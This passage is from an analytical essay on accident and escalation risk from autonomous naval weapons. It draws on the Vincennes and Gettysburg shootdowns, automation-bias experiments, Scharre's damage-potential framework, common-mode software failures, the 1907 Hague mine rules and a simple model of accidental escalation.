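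The *Vincennes* fits the definition of an unintended engagement less neatly than the *Yūgiri*. Rogers's missiles hit the contact he chose, but he meant to attack a fighter, and no one aboard meant to attack an airliner. The definition covers this case only if it refers to what the target actually was, rather than to a symbol on a screen. On that reading, an engagement can be unintended even when the weapon hits the contact its operator selected, so keeping a person "in the loop" does not rule out unintended engagements.

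### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American jets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet after its two crew members had ejected. The second followed another Super Hornet and passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Nobody died or was seriously injured.

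The *Truman*'s aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that this surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain so much that he called his superiors to raise concerns. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they labelled the last two jets "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

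Unlike the *Vincennes* crew, who misreported correct readings, the sailors on watch aboard the *Gettysburg* did not know that their equipment was failing. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the cruiser's IFF, which should have identified the jets, and in Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead might have provided a check on the identification, but its radar was also having problems.

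A voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report. By then both missiles had long since reached the aircraft or missed. The crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

Investigators blamed the captain's decision, which they called "neither responsible nor prudent", but also found that others at several levels could have prevented the accident. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasised poor cohesion in the strike group, too little joint training and a failure by others on the cruiser to challenge the captain's understanding of events. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group whose air defence it coordinated. The Navy removed the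 captain from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk from poor equipment and limited practice.

Human error alone does not explain the accident. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF fault was in software and affected ships across the fleet. They said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting problems in Aegis. Better training might have led someone to question what the screens showed, but if IFF had been working, they probably would not have needed to.

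### Automation bias

The cases do not all show people trusting machines too much. The *Vincennes* crew trusted one another over correct data from their computers, and the operator on the *Stark* had turned off the sound on his machine. The *Gettysburg* case comes closest to automation bias, because the investigation blamed a false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working. Accidents alone cannot show how common the bias is, since investigators rarely examine cases where a crew trusted a machine and it was right.

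Experiments can measure automation bias by controlling when the machine is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that usually told them when something needed attention, and others had only the gauges, which were always correct. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

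A human check on a machine is therefore not an independent check. If a weapon wrongly classified a ferry as hostile once in 1,000 encounters and an independent operator caught 90% of those errors, the combined error rate would be one in 10,000. If the operator instead accepted 65% of the machine's mistakes, the rate would be about one in 1,500. The 65% figure comes from students in a laboratory and should not be applied directly to naval crews, but the comparison shows how much a safety estimate can depend on an assumption about the operator.

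Horowitz and Kahn tested a task closer to a military one in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a computer or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly distrustful of it. People who knew a little about it relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If crews behave similarly, a short introduction to a new system might increase over-reliance, and crews would need enough training to learn when the system fails.

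Neither experiment reproduced the fear, noise and time pressure of a combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew directs its weapons. It is also unclear how far the effect would apply to people who practise with the same equipment for months. Crews could learn a system's weaknesses through experience, but they could also stop checking it after long periods without a failure.

### Mistakes made years before the accident

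Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that some of the causes of a shootdown lie in how armed forces bought and developed the software years earlier. Investigators usually concentrate on the last few minutes. The American armed forces have usually used "waterfall" development, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and the people who will use it test it near the end. By then it is often too late to change the basic design, as it was with Patriot.

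Ding expects this method to cause accidents by producing confusing displays, missing hazards that experienced users would have spotted, and leaving known faults in place because fixing them would mean starting again.

Ding tested the idea with process tracing, which involves reconstructing the decisions that led to an event and checking which explanation fits each step. He compared his explanation with two older ones. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are unavoidable in systems so complex and tightly connected that small faults spread before anyone understands them. According to high reliability theory, organisations can prevent such accidents if they have experienced operators and a strong safety culture. Ding chose accidents that seemed to suit the rival theories, which made the test harder for his own. His sources included declassified documents and interviews with contractors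 and officers.

In the *Vincennes* case, he found that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the contractor for Aegis, had pressed in the 1970s for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe, who had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War, lost the argument, so crews had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper. He recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with the designers in a single meeting of a few hours. Government auditors, drawing on interviews they held before the shootdown, also criticised the Aegis tests because crews could often guess when a test attack would come and from which direction. The official investigation recommended better altitude displays but never mentioned RCA.

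Ding also discusses a different explanation for the false reports of a descent. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's reconstruction suggests that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and that the old number passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about an aircraft that was descending. The official investigation had ruled out a related mix-up of track numbers between ships, so the cause of the error remains unsettled.

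Ding's second naval case was a collision that did not involve a weapon. In August 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had put the ship's new navigation system into a backup mode, which let crew members at different stations take control of the steering. The crew then lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The system's touch screens gave less physical feedback than the levers they had replaced, and its designers had not consulted the Navy's own experts on how people use machines. Crews surveyed by the Navy after the accident overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

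The third accident case is the Patriot shootdowns, and the fourth case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, is a success. The US Air Force scheduled flights with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run, which works with users throughout a project. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the developers fixed it within 12 hours with the users' help.

The study makes a convincing case that poor development contributed to the *Vincennes* and *McCain* accidents, but it cannot show how much safer a different method would make weapons. Waterfall development was the normal method for decades, so it also produced many systems that never had a serious accident. The study's one success was a scheduling tool used in a 17-day operation, and Ding notes that its failure would have had different consequences from a weapon's failure. He also doubts that constant updates suit the most dangerous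 systems, such as those that control nuclear weapons.

The *Gettysburg* accident, which the study does not cover, is consistent with the argument. The Navy found and began to fix a fleet-wide software problem only after long combat operations and the loss of a jet. An official who approves a weapon based on its hardware and its crew's training could easily miss such a fault.

### Drone boats off California, 2025

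Uncrewed vessels can cause harm even when they are unarmed. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the US Navy had two accidents with drone boats during tests off California that summer. In the first, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, which capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical treatment.

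Some weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it in the side, rode up over its deck and landed back in the water. A person familiar with the tests told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and software from another company.

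Neither accident involved an engagement, but both matter for armed vessels. A craft that moves when its handlers believe it is idle has failed to do what they intended, and such a failure could do more harm if the craft carried weapons. Both accidents also involved the connection between separately developed systems, where a company that tested only its own product could miss a fault. But these were early trials of small boats, and a navy should want such faults to appear in trials.

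Less is known about accidents in war. No official investigation of a 2026 accident with an armed drone boat or an automated ship defence in the Black Sea, the Red Sea or the Gulf appears to be public. This is weak evidence that no such accident occurred, because the US Navy took almost a year to publish its findings on the *Gettysburg*, and countries at war have strong reasons to hide how their weapons fail.

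### Why the record cannot give an error rate

Three shootdowns in 36 years are not enough to show that these accidents are extremely rare. To calculate a rate, a navy would also need to know how many friendly and civilian aircraft its ships had tracked while ready to fire. Even with that figure, the estimate would be rough. If accidents occur at random at a steady average rate, a single accident is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true average anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6 accidents over the same amount of use, a more than 200-fold range.

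Near misses would provide more data, but navies seldom publish them. The public learned that the *Gettysburg* had targeted a third jet because the loss of the first one led to a formal investigation. If both missiles had missed, the Navy might have kept the episode secret, although some accounts by the aircrew reached social media before the official release. Marine Corps Times reported that investigators found the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be acting to prevent a repeat.

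Official accounts can also be incomplete or wrong. The Navy withheld names, punishments and many of the conclusions from the *Gettysburg* report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral Crowe told the public after the *Vincennes* shootdown that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor, when it had been climbing inside it. The ship's data tapes later showed the error. No comparable data are public for the *Yūgiri*, so it is difficult to judge how much the gun's design contributed.

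The record's biggest limitation is that it comes almost entirely from weapons that people controlled or supervised. A weapon without a crew would not misread an altitude out of fear, as someone on the *Vincennes* may have done, but it would also have no one to doubt a bad sensor or decide to wait, as Rogers did at 20 miles. Whether removing the crew would prevent more accidents than it caused depends on the weapon's sensors, its rules and the waters where it operates, and accidents involving crewed ships provide little evidence about whether it would.

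## How one fault can become many

Each of the shootdowns described so far, at sea and in Iraq, destroyed one aircraft. People were close enough to see that something had gone wrong and to stop firing. An autonomous weapon might have nobody in that position, and a navy might own hundreds of copies with the same fault. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, built his 2016 framework around this difference. He accepted that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one that people control, but asked how much harm it could do when it failed.

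### How much harm one failing weapon can do

Scharre starts with the hazard of the task, meaning what could happen if the machine does its job wrong. The hazard depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. A self-driving car is less dangerous on a closed track than in a crowded street, and a missile boat is less dangerous in empty ocean than in a shipping lane.

The type of human control largely determines how soon someone can correct a failure. If no one is supervising the weapon, people may not learn of a failure until the mission is over.

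A weapon's damage potential is the harm it can do after it fails, before someone corrects it or it stops. It depends on the hazard and the time from failure to correction. Scharre adds how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

In a hypothetical example, a drone boat carries eight missiles and can launch one every 30 seconds. While it is in a busy shipping lane, a software fault makes it classify merchant ships as enemy warships.

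| Type of control | What happens | Missiles fired at merchant ships |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator approves one launch, sees the mistake and refuses the rest | 1 |
| Operator-supervised | The operator takes 100 seconds to notice the mistake and stop the boat | 4 |
| Unsupervised | The boat fires until it has no missiles left, after three and a half minutes | 8 |

An alert operator might refuse even the first launch, but one with automation bias might approve several. Supervision helps little if the weapon fires quickly. If the boat could launch a missile every five seconds, it would fire all eight before the supervisor reacted, as it would with no supervisor.

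Supervision is a weaker safeguard on a drone boat than on a ship's Phalanx gun because the boat's supervisor is not on board. Most operator-supervised weapons today are on crewed ships, vehicles or bases, where someone can walk over and cut the power. The supervisor of a drone boat can stop it only through a radio link and the boat's own software, so a fault or a hacker that affects the rest of the boat could also disable the stop command.

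The boat also needs a rule for what to do if the link breaks. Scharre distinguishes three:

- **Fail-safe:** the boat attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
- **Fail-dangerous:** the boat may also use limited force to defend itself.
- **Fail-deadly:** the boat may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

An enemy who jams the link to a fail-deadly boat turns a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one.

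### A hundred boats with one fault

In a common-mode failure, one fault makes many copies of a system fail together. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which lost outside power in the earthquake of March 2011. Its backup generators started as planned, but then a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the plant's 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 generators. Having 13 generators protected the plant if one or two broke down, but the flood reached nearly all of them.

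Scharre therefore wants armed forces to consider the total damage that all weapons of one type operating at the same time could do. Together, 100 of the drone boats could fire 800 missiles.

Suppose that each of the 100 boats has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on each mission. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k boats fail is:

P(k failures) = C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

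Here p is 1 in 10,000 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k boats out of 100. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten boats, but the chance that any particular ten all fail is 10⁻⁴⁰, so the chance of exactly ten failures is about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷. Adding the chances of 11 or more failures barely changes this figure. If all the boats instead share one fault that appears on 1 mission in 10,000, either every boat fails or none does.

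| Per mission | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that at least one boat fails | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 10⁻²⁷ | 0.01% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 0.01% |

The averages are identical, but only the fleet with the shared fault has a worrying tail risk. Like the missile ships in the earlier example, that fleet looks safer for a long time. It would have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 missions without a failure, while the other fleet would average about ten failures.

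In real fleets, failures are neither fully independent nor fully shared. A shared fault usually needs a trigger, such as an unusual radar echo, and boats in different seas will not all meet it on the same day. But even a little sharing makes the independent figure meaningless. If only 1% of each boat's failure risk came from a fault common to the whole fleet, the chance of all 100 failing together would be one in a million per mission. That is more than 10²⁰ times the independent figure for just ten boats. A figure like 10⁻²⁷ comes mostly from assuming that the failures are unconnected.

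Scharre argues that people are less prone to mass failure because thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is largely true. For example, the crews of the *Coontz* and the *Stark* reacted very differently to similar Iraqi approaches. But crews also share rules, training and equipment, such as the Gulf instructions that the *Vincennes* was following and the faulty identification software on the *Gettysburg*. Human errors are therefore correlated too, though less closely than errors in identical software.

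### What makes failures coincide

Shared software is the most obvious way for one fault to become many. According to Scharre, eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line. Testing had not revealed the fault, even though the line's location was well known.

Scharre cites estimates that typical software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing has sometimes reduced the rate to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lower rates, a program as long as the F-35 fighter's, which has more than 20 million lines, would contain roughly 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but every copy of the program would contain all of them.

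Programs with different designs can make the same mistakes if they are trained on the same data. If a collection of ship images contains no ferries in fog, any model trained on it may misjudge one. In the satellite-image tests described earlier, all six models did much worse on images from an unfamiliar satellite, so having several of them vote would probably not have fixed the problem.

An update sent to a whole fleet can introduce the same new fault in every system overnight. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The computers belonged to thousands of organisations that had little else in common.

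Systems that work properly on their own can also fail when they interact. The two drone boats that collided off California in 2025 came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, Reuters reported. Scharre's main example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. American regulators concluded that one automated program had completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken hours, and that fast trading programs at other firms had reacted to the sale and to one another. Other researchers dispute parts of this account, but most who have studied the crash think automated trading at least made it worse. Trading firms do not show one another their programs, and rival navies would have even less reason to share theirs.

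The closest known naval case of many boats failing together caused no reported harm. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a post on the blog Law in Action. Crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day to tow them in. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping was presumably the cautious response for each boat, but as a group the stopped boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the dark.

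### An enemy who repeats a trick

The calculations so far assume that failures happen by chance. In war, an enemy also looks for failures and chooses when to cause them. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the adversary as "actively conspiring against success".

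An enemy could hack a weapon or feed it false data (spoofing). Scharre also describes "behavioral hacking", in which the enemy learns how a weapon reacts and exploits those reactions without breaking into anything. For example, a barge carrying metal reflectors might produce the radar echo of a frigate. Software can also be wrong in ways people would not expect. Scharre cites a 2015 study by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, in which image-recognition networks labeled pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence.

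Suppose 1 in 10,000 inputs triggers a dangerous fault. An enemy who captured a boat and tried inputs at random would have a 50% chance of finding a bad one within about 6,900 attempts, which a computer could run quickly. Any boat that received that input afterwards would have a close to 100% chance of failing. The 1 in 10,000 estimate would still apply to ordinary traffic, but not to combat against an enemy who used that input.

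Planners can point out that once an enemy uses a trick, the navy can study it and send a correction to every boat, which is much faster than retraining thousands of sailors. They can add that most tricks would aim to make the boats miss or waste missiles, since making them attack a neutral ship or their own fleet would be harder. But because the navy could correct the fault after one use, the enemy would have good reason to save the trick for a day when many boats were at sea.

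People also fall for deception, but Scharre points out that they can question an instruction that makes no sense. A crew that heard an unexplained radio order to attack its own side would suspect a trick, while software would flag the order only if someone had thought to program a check.

### Why some accidents are "normal"

Normal accidents theory, one of the two older theories that Ding compared with his own, comes from a 1984 book by the American sociologist Charles Perrow. He called the accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they happen often. Two properties make a system prone to them.

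Complexity and tight coupling can turn one fault into many. A system is complex in this sense when its parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means there is no slack between the parts, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

Scharre retells Perrow's main example, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not reach the reactor. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator light failed too.

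All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one, by which time a third of the cooling water in the reactor core had escaped. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion. Each fault was minor and preventable on its own, but the operators could not have prepared for the combination because nobody had imagined it.

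A fleet of autonomous boats could have both properties. Even its designers would find its recognition software hard to interpret, and the boats would share data and react to one another within seconds. UNIDIR adds that machine learning makes hidden interactions more likely, because engineers can test a trained network but cannot formally prove how it will behave. Requiring an operator to approve each launch loosens what Perrow calls coupling, because one wrong engagement no longer leads straight to the next. It also delays each launch, which is a military disadvantage.

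Perrow's theory is better at comparing designs than at predicting accidents. It gives no accident rate, and it is difficult to disprove because its supporters can always say that a system with a clean record has not run for long enough. Perrow advised weighing a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives, and giving up the systems that come out worst.

### The reply from carriers and submarines

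The rival high-reliability theory draws on organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers. UNIDIR reproduces a comparison of the two theories by the political scientist Scott Sagan. According to high-reliability theory, leaders put safety first, duplicate important parts, let people on the spot make decisions, train constantly and learn from small errors. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, a junior sailor who sees a loose tool can stop a landing.

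The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years on average. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that controls the design, materials, construction and testing of submarines. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost only one submarine since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been SUBSAFE-certified.

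At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so luck cannot explain the improvement. SUBSAFE may not account for all of it, because the submarines also changed a great deal. But the record shows that people can make a complex and dangerous military system much safer, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Perrow.

The pessimists in Sagan's comparison answer that safety always competes with other goals, and that organisations hide their mistakes as well as learning from them. They also argue that extra safeguards add complexity and can encourage people to take more risks. Even the handling of nuclear weapons has had serious lapses. In 2007 an American B-52 bomber flew between two bases with six nuclear weapons aboard, and neither the crew nor the ground staff knew until the next day.

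### Would the same methods work for autonomous fleets?

Standards like SUBSAFE's would probably work best for the jobs that people do ashore. A navy could run a similar programme for a drone boat's most important parts, such as the stop command and the circuit that arms the missiles, and keep uncertified boats in port. It could also control updates as strictly as SUBSAFE controls materials. A single navy could do this for its own boats even if Scharre is right that it is "effectively impossible" to apply such standards to all autonomous weapons in many countries.

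The methods that carrier crews use to prevent accidents would work less well on armed drone boats. Carrier crews launch and land aircraft many times a day, so they make small errors and correct them. An armed drone boat might go years without firing at a real target. It also has no junior sailor aboard who can spot something odd and call a halt. Fleet-wide data recording could replace some of that experience, since a near miss on one boat could lead to a correction on all of them. But the recording would have to capture errors that the software did not recognise as errors.

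Duplication also protects less against software faults than against mechanical ones. A spare pump is useful because it will probably not break at the same moment as the first, but a second copy of the same software will make the same mistake at the same moment.

The biggest difference is that an enemy responds to what commanders do, whereas water pressure does not change in response to SUBSAFE. Commanders therefore have reasons to give up some safety. UNIDIR notes that a commander might choose radio silence to achieve surprise, even though it would prevent operators from monitoring the weapon. The same commander might not want the weapon to be too predictable, because an enemy could exploit that. The submarine record counts only losses outside combat, so it provides little evidence of how safety practices hold up against such pressures.

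### Limiting the damage

Limiting damage has an advantage over trying to prevent failure because it works even if nobody knows how likely a failure is. The 100 boats in the example could fire 800 missiles in error. If the navy armed only 20 of them at a time, with two missiles each, the shared fault would be just as likely to appear, but the boats could fire at most 40 missiles in error, a 95% reduction. However, the fleet would also have only 40 missiles ready when a real enemy arrived.

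Limits on a weapon's flight time and search area both reduce its chances of finding a wrong target. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position the crew knows or suspects. The Israeli Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one target, but the Harpy has over 30 times as long to find a wrong one. A drone with the same seeker and several missiles could hit several wrong targets in one flight.

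A limit on target types helps if the permitted targets look very different from everything else. A boat that may attack only fast objects coming straight towards it is less likely to hit a ferry than one that may attack any large ship. But the boat's own software has to apply this limit, so a fault in recognising targets could make the limit fail. Limits on area also depend on the boat having an accurate position, and an enemy can jam satellite navigation.

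Ammunition is the most dependable limit because no software fault can fire a missile that is not aboard. A timer that cuts power to the launcher is nearly as dependable if it is separate from the boat's main computer. If the same program identifies targets and runs the timer, one fault could make both fail.

Navies can also limit how many boats share a fault. They could send an update to ten boats first and wait before sending it to the rest, or use more than one supplier. In a 2025 test, the Navy's drone boats ran autonomy software from two companies, L3Harris and Anduril, according to an account excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were*. If 50 boats used each program, and each program had its own 1 in 10,000 fault, the average number of failures would not change. The chance of a mass failure would double, but it would almost always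 involve 50 boats instead of 100.

However, separately written programs are not fully independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people each write a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Mixing software from different companies also creates new interactions, such as those that contributed to the California collisions.

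Stock exchanges use another kind of limit, called a circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, breakers tripped more than 1,000 times across American exchanges. A fleet could have a similar rule, so that all boats hold their fire after three launches until someone reviews those launches. But unlike an exchange, which can stop trading for everyone, a navy can stop only its own side, so an enemy who learned the rule could sacrifice three decoys and then attack.

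### The 1907 rules on mines and torpedoes

Governments first tried to limit the damage from unsupervised weapons more than a century ago. Russia and Japan laid thousands of mines in their war of 1904–1905, and many kept sinking ships after it ended. China told the 1907 Hague peace conference that the mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors, according to *The Peace Conference* (1907), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*. The American government had already said in a letter from the State Department (1906) that it would favour an agreement on mines that could drift into the path of shipping.

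Britain wanted to abolish floating mines. According to The Spectator (1914), the German delegate argued that navies needed wide discretion in war. The compromise, the Hague Convention on submarine mines, limited how long the mines could stay dangerous instead of banning them.

The Convention's text, which the State Department publishes, also requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. Like the one-hour limit on unanchored mines and the rule on torpedoes that miss, this shortens what Scharre describes as the time from failure to the end of the danger. A mine drifting at one knot travels one nautical mile in an hour but could travel about 720 in a month, so the rules also limit the area at risk. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop of legal experts, explains that the hour was also meant to give a fleeing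 warship time to drop mines behind it and escape.

These technical rules are clear, and an inspector could check them by examining a mine. Much of the rest is weaker:

- States that owned older mines had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline.
- States had to announce dangerous areas only "as soon as military exigencies permit".
- The Convention applied only if every state fighting in the war had joined it.

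The last condition formally weakened the Convention the most, because Russia never joined and so the Convention did not strictly bind anyone in the First World War. Germany mined the English coast throughout the war, mainly with anchored mines laid by submarines, and Britain had to sweep for mines almost continuously to keep its ports open, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925). People also occasionally found drifting mines. Levie concluded in *Mine Warfare and International Law* (1972) that the mining campaigns of both world wars had amply shown that the 1907 controls were insufficient.

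The Convention's text also covers only contact mines, not the influence mines that came later. Chatham House regards the Convention's rules on contact mines as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, argues more cautiously that the Convention itself may not be customary but reflects principles that are, such as the duty to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. He finds that several countries' military manuals apply the rules to all naval mines, and that none he reviewed rules this out.

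The Estonian cargo ship *Helt* sank near Odesa in March 2022, reportedly after a drifting mine hit it. That September, a mine that had apparently broken loose damaged a Romanian minesweeper. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. Plotnikov writes that it is impossible to tell whether storms tore the drifting mines from their moorings or someone released them deliberately.

Clearing mines is also slow. In August 2026 the American military said it had cleared Iranian mines from the recognised shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz (Schuler, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). The work took four and a half months, and Iran maintained that only it knew where the mines were (Kazianis, *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*, 2026).

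The 1907 rules may have saved some ships, though nobody can count how many survived because a mine switched itself off. Navies also had a selfish reason to comply, since a drifting mine can sink the ships of the navy that laid it. But even with good compliance, if the deactivation device failed on 1% of 10,000 mines, 100 of them would stay live.

Plotnikov thinks some of the rules could apply to sea drones that work like mines. If a state anchored armed drones off an enemy's coast, for example, it would have to remove them after the war. The one-hour rule could also apply to a drone boat, which would disarm itself an hour after losing contact with its operators. That would limit the damage from a runaway boat, but it would also let an enemy disarm the boat by jamming it for an hour. Navies want autonomous boats largely because the boats could keep fighting while jammed.

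Some lawyers already accept an exception that would remove the cap. The Chatham House summary says that mines able to tell targets apart need not become harmless when they break loose, because their users should program them to attack only lawful targets. A navy could make the same argument for drone boats with good recognition software. But exempting the boats would remove the time limit on the harm that a shared fault in that software could cause on any of them.

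## Escalation: how an accident at sea could start or widen a war

A failing weapon's range and ammunition limit the direct harm it can do. But if it hits another state's warship, that state's response could do much greater harm. A single missile fired by mistake might lead to an apology or to a war, and the navy that fired it would only partly control what happened next.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

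Inadvertent escalation occurs when an act starts or widens a conflict though nobody meant it to. Analysts often use a separate term, accidental escalation, when the first act was itself a mistake. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes the two by whether someone planned the act. It gives the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964 as an example of accidental escalation. Bad weather and false radar returns led American forces to report a North Vietnamese torpedo-boat attack that apparently never happened. Its example of inadvertent escalation is Germany's march through Belgium in 1914, which Germany planned without expecting Britain to declare war over it.

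In deliberate escalation, a government widens a conflict because it wants to. One crisis can include accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. Suppose a government's drone boat accidentally sinks a rival's patrol ship because its software misread a radar echo. The rival inadvertently escalates by destroying the radar station that it thinks guided the boat, unaware that the station also gives warning of nuclear attack. The first government then deliberately escalates by seizing a disputed island that it has wanted for years. Better target recognition would have prevented the sinking, but the government could have found another excuse to seize the island.

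The Gulf of Tonkin incident involved both accident and intent. According to CNAS, the American defence secretary appears to have lied to Congress and the public about it because he wanted the United States more deeply involved in Vietnam.

### A chain of four steps

For an accident to become a war, a weapon must first hit a rival's forces by mistake. The rival must read this as an attack, its forces must fire back, and the fighting must then spread. The yearly risk is the product of the four steps:

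risk of war per year = e × a × r × w

Here e is the average number of such unintended engagements a year, a is the chance that the rival reads one as an attack, r is the chance that it then fires back, and w is the chance that return fire leads to a wider war. With invented values:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.00006

That is 6 in 100,000 a year. Over 20 years the risk is 1 − (1 − 0.00006)²⁰, or about 0.12%, which is roughly 1 in 830.

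Doubling any of the four values doubles the result, so the formula gives them equal weight. In practice, most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the value that people know least about. The ranges below are also invented, but they are wider where there is less evidence.

| Step | Value used | Possible range | Resulting risk of war per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended engagement | 0.05 a year | 0.01 to 0.2 | 1.2 to 24 in 100,000 | Accidents with crewed ships |
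| Read as an attack | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 1.5 to 24 in 100,000 | A few real cases |
| Return fire | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 2 to 18 in 100,000 | A few real cases, some wargames |
| Wider war | 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 60 in 100,000 | Almost none |

The chance of a wider war affects the answer most, changing it 200-fold across its range, and it is the step weapons engineers can do least about. The number of engagements is easier to estimate. Of the three naval shootdowns described earlier, only the one by the *Vincennes* involved a rival state's aircraft, which gives a very rough rate for crewed ships of one in 36 years, or 0.03 a year.

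The risk over 20 years is one in a million if every value is at the bottom of its range and 44% if every value is at the top. Few people would defend either extreme, but a planner and a critic could each choose reasonable-looking numbers and get estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds.

Multiplying the four values can also give a misleading result when all of them are sensible averages, because a crisis would probably raise them all at once. In the next example, one year in ten is a crisis year, and the averages are the same as before.

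| | Calm year | Crisis year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended engagements | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the rival reads one as an attack | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Chance of return fire | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| Chance of a wider war | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Risk of war that year | 0.001% | 1.2% | 0.12% |

The risk over 20 years is now about 2.5%, some 21 times higher than the earlier figure of about 0.12%. This averages about 0.12% a year, but 99% of the risk falls in the crisis years, so a long calm period would provide very little evidence about it. Crises are also when commanders have the best reasons to switch weapons to automatic.

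### What autonomy changes

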